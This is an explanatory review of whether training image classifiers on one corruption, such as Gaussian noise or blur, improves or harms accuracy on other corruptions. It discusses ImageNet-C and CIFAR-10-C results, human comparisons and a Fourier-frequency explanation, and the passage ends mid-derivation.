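# Training an image classifier on one corruption: what carries over to other corruptions and what is lost

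## Corruptions, benchmarks and what counts as transfer

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. It learns from labelled pictures, most of them clear photographs. Cameras also produce grainy, blurred and fogged pictures, and a network trained on clean photographs loses much of its accuracy on these, usually far more than people do. An obvious remedy is to degrade some of the training pictures as well. Nobody can list in advance every way a picture may be degraded, so the value of this remedy depends on how well the network handles degradations left out of training. Training on noisy pictures might improve a network's accuracy on blurred ones, leave it unchanged or reduce it, and experiments since 2016 have found all three outcomes.

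A corruption degrades an image but leaves its subject recognisable. The survey *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes corruptions as visible distortions. This distinguishes them from adversarial noise, a change too slight to see that an attacker computes to fool a particular network.

Severity is the strength of a corruption, and the standard benchmarks use five levels. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) give the levels for Gaussian noise as standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Two corruptions at the same level are not necessarily equally hard to classify. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that AlexNet, a network from 2012,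 misclassified 56.5 per cent of pictures with altered brightness and 92.3 per cent of pictures with impulse noise, averaged over the five levels.

### The corruption types

Twelve types recur in the experiments on transfer.

- Gaussian noise adds to every pixel an independent random amount from a normal distribution; low light can cause it.
- Shot noise, also known as Poisson noise, arises because light reaches the sensor in discrete units.
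- Impulse noise scatters pixels of extreme colour over the picture, as bit errors can.
- Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel, with a set probability, fully black or fully white.
- Speckle noise adds random amounts that tend to be larger where the original pixel is brighter.
- Uniform noise adds to each pixel an amount between −w and w, with every value in that range equally likely.
- Defocus blur is the blur of a picture that is out of focus.
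- Motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly.
- Zoom blur appears when the camera moves rapidly towards the object.
- Glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window.
- Fog lays a computer-generated haze over the picture, with a different cloud for each image.
- A contrast corruption changes the spread between dark and light, in most experiments by narrowing it.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) implements the last of these by multiplying each pixel value by the contrast level c and adding (1 − c)/2. At a contrast of 30 per cent, black moves from 0 to 0.35 and white from 1 to 0.65, so the whole picture is confined to a narrow range of greys.

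The name of a corruption does not always cover every change made to the image. Geirhos and colleagues convert pictures to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30 per cent before adding uniform or salt-and-pepper noise, so their networks trained on "uniform noise" have also trained on grey, low-contrast pictures. They also clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. At their strongest uniform noise, clipping turns 44.4 per cent of pixels fully black or fully white, much as salt-and-pepper noise would.

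### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made one of them, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories. They sorted the types into four groups and supplied one extra type per group so that researchers can tune their methods without using the test corruptions.

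| Group | Types in ImageNet-C | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Saturate |

Elastic stretches or contracts small regions of the image, pixelate imitates an enlarged low-resolution image, and JPEG adds compression artefacts. Among the extra types, Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker. The table does not include uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise.

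CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories. Papers differ in which corruptions they include, so two averages reported on CIFAR-10-C can cover different ones. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) uses 15 types, while Wang and colleagues count 19, which is the standard list plus the extra types. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) also reports 15, but includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur and omits Gaussian noise and frost.

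Hendrycks and Dietterich store the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Yin and colleagues avoid this by applying the corruptions in memory, which limits them to 12 of the 15 types.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, because a network fitted to those types would look more robust than it is. They allow other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, as well as the usual cropping and mirroring. They ask anyone who does train on the test corruptions to say so clearly. Mintun and colleagues raise the same concern, that a developer who knows the test corruptions can trivially adapt to the test by adding them to the training set.

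An experiment on transfer often has to break this rule, since it may train on one listed type to examine the others. That does little harm if readers can tell which scores are for corruptions used in training. Rusak and colleagues put those scores in brackets and report a second ImageNet-C average, the non-noise average, which leaves out the three noise types. They also train one network on speckle noise, which is outside the main list. *BIRD* (2025) separates training from testing in another way, by training "teacher" networks on the main corruption types and testing the "student" networks that learn from them only on the four extra ones.

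### Gaussian augmentation

Much of the dispute concerns one training corruption, Gaussian noise. Gaussian augmentation adds an independent, normally distributed value to every pixel of a training image, clips the results to the range 0 to 1, and leaves the label unchanged. The standard deviation of the noise, sigma, sets its strength.

Researchers do this in two ways that share a name. Yin and colleagues add noise to every training picture, each time picking a new strength uniformly at random between zero and a maximum. The maximum is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, so the average strength is half the maximum. Rusak and colleagues take a network already trained on clean ImageNet pictures and continue training it on batches in which half the pictures are clean and half have noise. The noise has either one fixed sigma or a sigma picked from a short list.

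The sigma that Yin and colleagues report is the maximum noise strength, whereas Rusak and colleagues, in their fixed-sigma runs, report the strength actually used. Rusak and colleagues use a sigma of 0.5 for one of their main networks, and at that strength about a third of the noise draws would push a mid-grey pixel past black or white.

### The transfer grid

A grid is a natural layout for a transfer experiment, with one trained network per column and one test corruption per row. In the sketch below, which has three corruptions, each arrow runs from the training corruption to the test corruption.

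| Tested on | Trained on clean pictures | Trained on noise | Trained on blur | Trained on low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | baseline | specialist | blur → noise | contrast → noise |
| Blur | baseline | noise → blur | specialist | contrast → blur |
| Low contrast | baseline | noise → contrast | blur → contrast | specialist |

The diagonal holds the results for the specialists, the networks tested on the corruption they were trained on. These results show the accuracy attainable when the training and test corruptions match. Every off-diagonal cell is a possible case of transfer.

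Geirhos and colleagues built a grid of this kind with ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. They regrouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained every network from scratch, the baseline on ordinary colour pictures and each of the others on a single corruption. Training covered all the strengths used in the tests, but the grid shows accuracy at one intermediate strength per corruption. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.25 per cent. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) contains another grid, of ResNet-50 networks trained on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions, with type and severity drawn at random for each picture.

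Transfer from corruption A to corruption B is a difference between two cells in the same row:

T(A → B) = accuracy on B after training on A − accuracy on B of the clean-trained baseline

The result is in percentage points and can be negative. It also depends on the direction of transfer, since training on noise may help with blur more than training on blur helps with noise.

The size of T means little without knowing how much there was to gain. Dividing by the specialist's own gain gives the recovered share:

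recovered share = T(A → B) / T(B → B)

In a hypothetical example, a baseline trained on clean images classifies 40 per cent of motion-blurred images correctly, a network trained on Gaussian noise 46 per cent, and one trained on motion blur 70 per cent. Transfer from noise to motion blur is then 46 − 40 = 6 points. Training on motion blur itself gains 30 points, so the noise-trained network achieves 6/30, or 20 per cent, of that gain.

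Both measures are fair only if the baseline is the same network with the same amount of training. Geirhos and colleagues saw accuracy rise when they combined pairs of corruptions in training, but they had also doubled the training from 100 to 200 passes through the data. They attributed much of the rise to the longer training, because a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with it.

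The recovered share is unreliable where the baseline already does well. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yin and colleagues, the clean-trained network scores 94.9 per cent on brightness changes and 96.3 per cent on clean pictures. A specialist that closed this gap entirely would gain only 1.4 points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point would change the recovered share considerably.

Many papers instead report a summary of the whole column, such as mean accuracy or mean corruption error, which averages a network's errors relative to a reference model's. A reader cannot tell from such a summary which cells rose and which fell.

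### What "does not transfer" can mean

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* concludes that training on one corruption or one set of them "does not transfer well to other corruptions", with some exceptions. Similar phrases are common in the literature and are used for three quite different results.

One possible outcome is no gain, with T at about zero. In the invented example, the noise-trained network would score 40 per cent on motion blur, the same as the baseline. Geirhos and colleagues found something close to this between two kinds of noise: a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise stayed near guessing level on uniform noise, and vice versa. But their clean-trained baseline was also near guessing level on both, so accuracy had almost no room to fall. These results can therefore rule out a useful gain but could hardly have shown a loss.

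The phrase can also mean a loss, where T is clearly below zero. If the noise-trained network scored 31 per cent on motion blur, T would be −9 points, and clean training would have been better for blurred pictures. Geirhos and colleagues report losses for some pairs in their grid and slight gains for a few others. When there is a loss, rather than a T of zero, whoever trains the network must decide which corruption matters more.

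A gain can also be real but far below the specialist's. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on all their manipulations except one, either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. The networks reached 11 to 14 per cent on the noise type they had not seen, where a specialist reaches more than 70. With guessing level as the baseline, the recovered share is about 12 per cent at best. Geirhos and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, which is reasonable if the specialist is the standard. Someone who asks only whether the added training helped would call it a small success. Part of the disagreement among researchers comes from this difference in standards, and a reader can settle it by looking at T and the recovered share together.

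### Four positions

The papers also disagree about when training on one corruption helps with others, and why. Geirhos and colleagues argue that it teaches a network to handle that corruption but does not, in general, help with others. Yin and colleagues argue that training on noise improves accuracy on corruptions that mainly disturb fine detail but lowers it on those, such as fog and contrast, that mainly alter broad, gradual variation in the image. Rusak and colleagues argue that training on noise helps with most other corruptions if the noise has the right strength and the training data still includes clean images. Mintun and colleagues argue that the gain depends on how closely the degradations used in training resemble the test corruption in their effect on a network's internal features.

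## The case that training on one corruption fixes only that corruption

The strongest version of this position is that a network can do very well on any corruption in its training set and still learn nothing general about degraded pictures. Training rewards a network for correct answers on the pictures it sees, however it arrives at them. If all those pictures have the same kind of damage, the network can rely on features specific to that damage. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels fully black or fully white and leaves the rest unchanged, so a network could do well by ignoring the black and white ones. This would not help with uniform noise, which alters practically every pixel. The example is hypothetical, but such a habit would explain how a network could excel on one corruption and fail on another that looks much the same to a person.

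Poor transfer would be weak evidence for this position if the specialists also did badly on the corruption they were trained on. The corrupted images might contain too little information, or the network might be too weak to use it. Supporting the position therefore requires evidence of both high accuracy on the training corruption and little or no gain on others.

### One network per corruption

Geirhos and colleagues provide both in their ResNet-50 grid. It contains the clean-trained baseline and eight specialists, each trained on one corruption: greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only the fine detail), phase noise, rotation, salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise. Phase noise randomly shifts each of the waves that add up to a picture. The training set held about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures.

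The specialists consistently beat human observers by a large margin on the corruption they were trained on. So the corrupted pictures contain enough information for classification, and a standard network with standard training can use it.

The results are much less encouraging when a network is tested on a corruption it wasn't trained on, with a few slight gains and some losses. The starkest failure is between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which look alike to people. Networks trained on either one stayed near guessing level on the other.

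Training on more corruptions hardly improved accuracy on a corruption left out of training. The two networks trained on everything except one noise type reached high accuracy on all eight conditions they were trained on, roughly matching the specialists, so a single ResNet-50 can learn many corruptions at once. But on the missing noise type their accuracy was only 11 to 14 per cent, against more than 70 for a specialist. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that adding every corruption to the training set can't solve the problem, because the list of possible corruptions is endless.

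They also argue that the no-free-lunch theorem does not make losses on other corruptions unavoidable. The theorem, a mathematical result about learning methods, implies that better performance on some inputs must come with worse performance on others, but it covers all conceivable inputs, and corrupted photographs are a very small part of these. People do well on many corruptions at once, which would be impossible if the theorem forced a trade-off among them.

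The experiment is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. It uses one type of network, and the grid reports the noise results at only one strength. That strength is so hard for networks not trained directly on the noise that a partial benefit could not show, though one might appear in milder noise.

### Training on one kind of blur

The results for blur are different. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on sharp ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) for three passes through pictures with a chosen mixture of blurs. A disc-shaped blur with a radius of up to 8 pixels imitated defocus, random curved paths imitated camera shake, and a horizontal streak 8 pixels long imitated steady sideways motion. The table gives the percentage of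 pictures for which the true category was among the network's five best guesses.

| Tested on | Before fine-tuning | Sharp and defocus 4 | Sharp and defocus 8 | Defocus 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 16.1 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 73.2 | 79.6 | 60.5 | 88.8 |
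| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 88.5 |

Some of these results count clearly against the position. Fine-tuning on sharp pictures and camera shake raised accuracy on the stronger defocus by 21 points, about 79 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning on sharp pictures and that defocus itself. Training on the stronger defocus raised accuracy on camera shake by nearly 11 points, about 53 per cent of the gain from training on camera shake itself. These networks evidently learned something that applies to more than one kind of blur.

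Horizontal motion is the exception. The networks fine-tuned on a mixture of sharp and defocused pictures did 2 to 3 points worse on it than the original network, while training on sharp pictures and camera shake raised accuracy by 5 points. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion removes it in only one. The loss is less certain than the large gains, because the original network had trained on pictures at several sizes and the fine-tuned ones used a single size, so the fine-tuning procedure could account for part of a difference this small.

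The network fine-tuned only on radius-8 defocus fits the position best. It was the most accurate network on that blur, by half a point, but its accuracy fell from 90.9 to 16.1 per cent on sharp pictures and from 83.3 to 28.0 per cent on horizontal motion blur. It did worse than the original network even on milder defocus. Including sharp pictures in the training set prevented nearly all of this damage, so extreme specialisation depends partly on what else the network is trained on. The noise-specialised networks of Geirhos and colleagues were also trained without ordinary colour pictures.

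Vasiljevic and colleagues also compared the internal responses of a network that they had fine-tuned on sharp pictures and four strengths of defocus to sharp and blurred versions of an example picture. The responses differed in the early layers but became similar in the later ones, whereas those of the original network differed throughout. The blur came from the training set, so the comparison doesn't show whether this invariance extends to other blurs.

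### Experts for noise and blur

Different kinds of blur have much in common. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, ran a harder test with Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, which they chose because noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on each separately, leaving half of every batch clean and corrupting each of the other pictures at a random strength. They did this on four image sets: Caltech101 and Caltech256 (common objects), Scene67 (indoor scenes) and a set of 50 ImageNet categories.

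The score in the next table is the area under the curve of accuracy against corruption strength, which amounts to the average accuracy over all strengths. A score of 100 would mean perfect accuracy at every strength.

| Image set | Tested on | Tuned to clean pictures | Tuned to noise | Tuned to blur | Tuned to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Noise | 58 | 79 | 58 | 80 |
| Caltech101 | Blur | 35 | 40 | 71 | 68 |
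| Caltech256 | Noise | 34 | 54 | 37 | 52 |
| Caltech256 | Blur | 20 | 19 | 40 | 35 |
| Scene67 | Noise | 20 | 49 | 22 | 46 |
| Scene67 | Blur | 14 | 17 | 35 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 50 categories | Noise | 52 | 77 | 49 | 77 |
| ImageNet, 50 categories | Blur | 28 | 30 | 67 | 63 |

The specialists gained between 20 and 39 points on their own corruption. Transfer from noise to blur ranged from −1 to +5 points, and transfer from blur to noise from −3 to +3. The recovered share never exceeded 15 per cent. These results support the position well. They also have an advantage over the noise results of Geirhos and colleagues, because the clean-trained scores are well above guessing level, so losses would have been visible. The networks had also seen plenty of clean pictures, so a shortage of them cannot explain the poor transfer. But noise and blur are opposite corruptions, which makes low transfer more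 likely, and it would be risky to assume the same for pairs that have more in common.

In Dodge and Karam's experiment, the network tuned to both corruptions is within 5 points of the specialist in every row and is far better than either specialist on the other's corruption. These scores do not support the statement in their introduction that training one network on both corruptions does no better than training on a single one. They also cite earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which a jointly trained network made many more errors than the specialists did on their own corruptions. The accuracy lost by combining corruptions evidently varies between experiments, and it was small in Dodge and Karam's.

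They preferred to keep the specialists separate and combine their answers. A small additional network, the gating network, looks at the incoming picture and assigns a weight to each of three experts, one tuned to clean pictures, one to noise and one to blur. The combined probability of each category is

p(x) = w₁(x) · p_clean(x) + w₂(x) · p_noise(x) + w₃(x) · p_blur(x)

where x is the picture and the three weights sum to 1. For strong corruption the best weights favour the matching expert; for mild corruption they are nearly equal. Averaged over noise and blur, this mixture scored 2 to 5 points higher than the single network tuned to both.

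If training on one corruption fixes only that corruption, a mixture of experts is a natural response, but it does not remove the limitation, because the gating network can only choose among the experts it has. Dodge and Karam tested the mixture only on noise and blur, so its accuracy on other corruptions, such as fog, is unknown.

They tried to shrink the mixture by having the experts share some layers. When the experts had separate early layers but shared the last, fully connected ones, the average score on Caltech101 was 77, slightly above the full mixture's 76, with about 40 per cent of its parameters. A version of similar size that shared the early layers and kept only the last two separate scored 60. The order was the same on Caltech256 and Scene67, the other image sets for which they report this comparison. It seems that noise and blur require different early processing, while the later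 layers, which turn features into categories, can serve both. If so, a large part of the network needs no specialisation, which is a milder claim than the position makes.

### Leaving one corruption out

A leave-one-out experiment trains a network on every corruption in a list except one, then tests it on the missing one. Transfer is more likely in this setup than after training on a single corruption, so a failure is strong evidence that training on one corruption fixes only that corruption. A success doesn't show which of the training corruptions was responsible.

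The two networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained without one noise type are an early example. Mu and Gilmer (2019) ran a much larger experiment in *MNIST-C*, using MNIST, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits. They assembled 31 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, rotation and lines drawn across the digit. They trained a simple network on clean digits, then fine-tuned it on different selections of these corruptions.

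Fine-tuning on any single corruption restored full accuracy on that corruption, and fine-tuning on all 31 raised average accuracy from 90.4 to 98.0 per cent. But when the network was fine-tuned on 30 and tested on the missing one, average accuracy rose only to 91.7 per cent, about a sixth of the gain from training on all 31. This average may combine large gains on some corruptions with losses on others, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on many corruptions teaches a network to handle new ones.

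Yin and colleagues report a very different result on CIFAR-10-C in their appendix. For each corruption and severity, they trained a network on the other corruptions at the same severity. They could do this for 13 of their 15 corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, with the largest gains first.

| Missing corruption | Clean-trained baseline | Trained on the others |
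|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 93.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 |
| Pixelate | 73.2 | 93.7 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 94.1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| JPEG | 80.1 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Elastic | 86.0 | 92.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |

Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 corruptions. The column averages are 76.4 per cent for the baseline and 91.9 per cent for the networks trained on the other corruptions. This training closed about 78 per cent of the gap between corrupted and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and about 15 per cent on MNIST-C.

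Several differences could explain this. The CIFAR-10-C list contains several noises and several blurs, so removing one leaves similar ones in the training set. Matching the severity in training and testing also helped. The MNIST-C list has noises and blurs too, but it also includes changes that resemble few others, such as inverting the brightness values or replacing the digit with its outline. The two experiments also use different networks and images, and neither varies these factors one at a time.

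The results on CIFAR-10-C rule out the strict version of the position. Accuracy on impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 54 to 90 per cent when the training set included shot and speckle noise but no impulse noise. The network must therefore have learned something general, and training on one kind of noise can prepare it for another. Citing Geirhos and colleagues, Yin and colleagues write that naive training on different corruptions often transfers poorly to corruptions missing from the training set, although the results in their own appendix are mostly favourable.

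The weaker claim that training on many corruptions does not guarantee an improvement on the next one still holds, so anyone who trains a network has to test for it. Training on a dozen corruptions gained only 0.6 points on fog, even though the set included contrast and brightness changes, and accuracy on brightness fell by almost a point. Accuracy on brightness had almost no room to improve, but accuracy on fog was still more than 6 points below clean accuracy. Leave-one-out experiments also provide little evidence about training on a single corruption. The gain on glass blur might come from one of the other blurs or require several corruptions together.

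### The comparison with human observers

Supporters of this position cite human vision as their main evidence that a system can handle corruptions it has not practised on. If no system could, the degraded images alone would explain poor transfer, and there would be no reason to think a network could do better.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, using twelve kinds of image manipulation. They collected 82,880 human responses in a laboratory, usually with five or six observers per experiment. The observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the 16 categories. A noise pattern immediately followed each picture to limit the brain's use of slower feedback processes that the networks lack. People and networks did about equally well on changes of colour. People were more robust to all the other manipulations, slightly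 for low contrast and phase noise, and clearly for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering and rotation.

In an earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) added mild uniform noise, with a width of 0.1, to grey, low-contrast pictures. Human accuracy fell from 80.5 to 75.1 per cent, while VGG-16's fell from 89.9 to 44.0 per cent.

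These networks had not trained on noise, so the comparison does not show that people outperform networks that have. Two experiments with networks fine-tuned on the corruption being tested had different results. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people to tell ten dog breeds apart under noise or blur, with no time limit. The fine-tuned networks were much less accurate than people. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) used easier categories and showed pictures to eight people for 100 milliseconds. The fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy at most corruption strengths and fell behind only at the highest.

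The specialists of Geirhos and colleagues did better than people. A likely reason is that they were trained on far more pictures than Dodge and Karam's networks. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on a fifth of ImageNet, while Dodge and Karam fine-tuned on 250 pictures in their first experiment and 200 in their second. With enough examples of one corruption, a network can overtake people on it, but the specialists still lack people's competence across many corruptions.

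Some evidence suggests that specialists reach their accuracy in a different way from people. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the errors in the data of Geirhos and colleagues. They counted the pairs of categories with a lopsided confusion, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People had such a confusion in 71 per cent of pairs, specialists in 50 per cent, and networks trained on a mixture of corruptions in 58 per cent. Caglar and colleagues conclude that training on corruptions does not give networks the human pattern of widely spread, weak confusions. Some of the difference may reflect accuracy, since the trained networks made fewer errors than people and a pair without errors cannot be lopsided. But accuracy cannot explain all of it, because networks trained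 only on clean pictures were about as accurate as people and had lopsided confusions in even fewer pairs, around 45 per cent.

The main weakness of the human comparison is that people already have experience with degraded pictures. They have looked through fog, rain and dirty windows all their lives, and have seen many blurred and grainy photographs. Dodge and Karam make this point in both papers, and in the second they argue that comparing people with networks that never trained on corruptions gives people an unfair advantage. On this view, a person is more like a network trained on a very long list of corruptions than one trained on clean pictures.

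Geirhos and colleagues accept that people see many degradations over a lifetime, but reply that their observers had never seen many of the exact manipulations in the experiments. They add that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects through it. The reply is partly convincing, but their results support it unevenly. People did only slightly better than the networks on phase noise, which is among the manipulations least likely to occur outside a laboratory. They did much better on blur, which everyone has seen. They also did much better on rotation, but people sometimes see objects upside down or on their side.

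The human results show that one visual system can cope with a wide range of corruptions. They do not show how much of that ability comes from a general mechanism and how much from having seen something similar before, because every observer in these studies had prior visual experience and none of the studies measured people before and after practice on a single corruption.

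## The case that noise training gains on high-frequency corruptions and loses on low-frequency ones

Training on noise can greatly improve a network's accuracy on some other corruptions and greatly reduce it on others. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found the worst losses on fog and low contrast. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise of randomly varying strength. With a maximum sigma of 0.1, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 76.3 to 81.2 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the two corruptions where it fell.

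| Severity | Contrast: clean-trained | Contrast: sigma up to 0.1 | Contrast: sigma up to 0.4 | Fog: clean-trained | Fog: sigma up to 0.1 | Fog: sigma up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 77.1 | 50.7 | 94.8 | 86.1 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 63.7 | 36.5 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 52.0 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 91.7 | 64.1 | 38.6 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 76.6 | 38.0 | 24.0 |

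Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so at the highest severity even the network trained on the milder noise can hardly classify low-contrast pictures. The loss grows with the severity of the corruption and the strength of the training noise. Some of the damage from the stronger noise is general, since that network averaged 74.7 per cent over all the corruptions, below the baseline. On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found that noise training lowered accuracy by about 6 points on both fog and contrast, but on average this loss disappeared when they used the benchmark's stored JPEG files instead of applying the corruptions in memory.

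They left the cause open. Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is high for fine detail and low for broad, gradual variation. They hypothesized that noise in the training pictures makes fine detail unreliable, so the network comes to depend on broad patterns of light and dark. It would then do well on corruptions that disturb the detail and badly on those that disturb the broad patterns.

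### Pictures as sums of waves

The two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes across the whole picture, with its own direction, spacing, strength and position. Its frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. A wave with one cycle makes one half of the picture lighter than the other. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, the finest wave running from left to right has 16 cycles, so each stripe is one pixel wide. Low frequencies carry the shading and rough layout of a scene, while high frequencies carry texture, grain and the sharpness of edges.

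For a square picture X that is d pixels wide, with brightness X[a, b] at column a and row b, the transform is

F(X)[u, v] = Σₐ Σ_b X[a, b] · e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/d)

where u and v count the cycles across and down the picture and i is the square root of −1. The result for each pair (u, v) is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave and its angle gives the position of the stripes. When u and v are both zero, the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so the sum is the average brightness multiplied by the number of pixels.

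The squared size of F(X)[u, v] is the energy of that wave. The energies at all frequencies add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, apart from a constant factor, so we can measure what share of a picture's energy lies at low or high frequencies. The transform is also linear, so the transform of the difference between two pictures is the difference between their transforms. Researchers can therefore analyse the change a corruption makes separately from the picture underneath.

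### The spectrum of a corruption difference

Yin and colleagues apply the transform to C(X) − X, the difference between the corrupted picture C(X) and the original X. Transforming C(X) itself would be less informative, because it usually still contains most of the original, so its spectrum would look much like any photograph's. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they average the size of the transform over the validation pictures at severity 3.

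Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of its energy lies at low frequencies. Energy falls roughly with the square of frequency, so a wave with ten cycles across the image has about a hundredth of the energy of a wave with one.

Gaussian noise is called white because its expected energy is the same at every frequency. Each value of its Fourier transform is a sum of n independent pixel values, each with variance σ² and multiplied by a factor of size 1, so its expected squared size is nσ² at any frequency. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 frequencies, and only nine of them have at most one cycle in each direction. Those nine contain less than 1 per cent of the energy of white noise, but a large part of the energy of a photograph. Noise is therefore a high-frequency corruption only relative to natural images, which is how Yin and colleagues use the term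 throughout.

Blur also acts mainly on fine detail, though it removes energy instead of adding it. A Gaussian blur multiplies each wave by a factor h, close to 1 for broad waves and close to 0 for fine ones. Subtracting the original picture from the blurred one gives a difference whose transform is −(1 − h)F(X). This is almost zero at low frequencies, and at high frequencies it contains nearly all the picture's detail.

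For contrast, the spectrum follows from the definition. Let m be the mean of the picture and c the fraction of the contrast that remains. Then

C(X) = m + c(X − m)

C(X) − X = m + cX − cm − X = −(1 − c)(X − m)

The difference between the low-contrast picture and the original is the original with its mean removed, multiplied by c − 1. Its energy has the same distribution over frequencies as the original's, except at zero frequency, where it has none. In the copy of the benchmark's code in yamle, a Python library, c falls from 0.75 at the lowest severity to 0.15 at the highest for pictures of CIFAR-10 size, so at the highest severity the difference amounts to 85 per cent of the picture's variation. Lowering the contrast counts as a low-frequency change because the energy of the difference lies at much lower frequencies than that of noise or blur. Compared with natural images, it is neither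 high-frequency nor low-frequency, because the two spectra have the same shape.

Fog has a similar spectrum because of how the benchmark generates it. Hendrycks and Dietterich create the cloud with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid. It sets each midpoint to the average of its four neighbours plus a random amount, then repeats this on successively finer grids with smaller random amounts. Brightness therefore varies a lot over long distances but little between adjacent pixels.

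Let P be the cloud, with values from 0 to 1, M the brightest value in the picture and k the strength of the fog. The code in yamle adds k times the cloud to the picture and multiplies the result by a = M/(M + k), which keeps it from becoming too bright. Since ak equals (1 − a)M, this gives

C(X) = a(X + kP) = aX + (1 − a)MP

C(X) − X = (1 − a)(MP − X)

The foggy picture is a blend of the original and the cloud, so it differs from the original by the cloud minus a faded copy of the picture. The cloud and the picture both have most of their energy at low frequencies. For small pictures, the cloud's weight k rises from 0.2 to 1.5, so if the brightest pixel is white, the original's weight a falls from 0.83 to 0.40. The strongest fog therefore also cuts the picture's own contrast to 40 per cent. This makes it less surprising that the same networks fail on both fog and contrast, and it means the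 two losses are not independent evidence for the hypothesis.

### Why noise favours low frequencies

The hypothesis requires that a network can classify pictures using more than one kind of information. Yin and colleagues checked this by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30 per cent on pictures with only the lowest frequencies left, which looked like blobs of colour, and above 50 per cent on pictures with only high frequencies left, which looked nearly blank to people. Ordinary training doesn't favour either kind of information as long as both help the network classify clean pictures.

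A linear example shows why noise would change this. It is an illustration and does not come from Yin and colleagues' paper. Suppose that a filter has to recover a clean picture from a noisy one, and that all it can do is multiply each wave by a number g, its gain. Let S be the average energy of the clean picture at some frequency and N the energy of the noise. With a gain of g, the filter loses a fraction 1 − g of the wave and lets through a fraction g of the noise, so the expected squared error is

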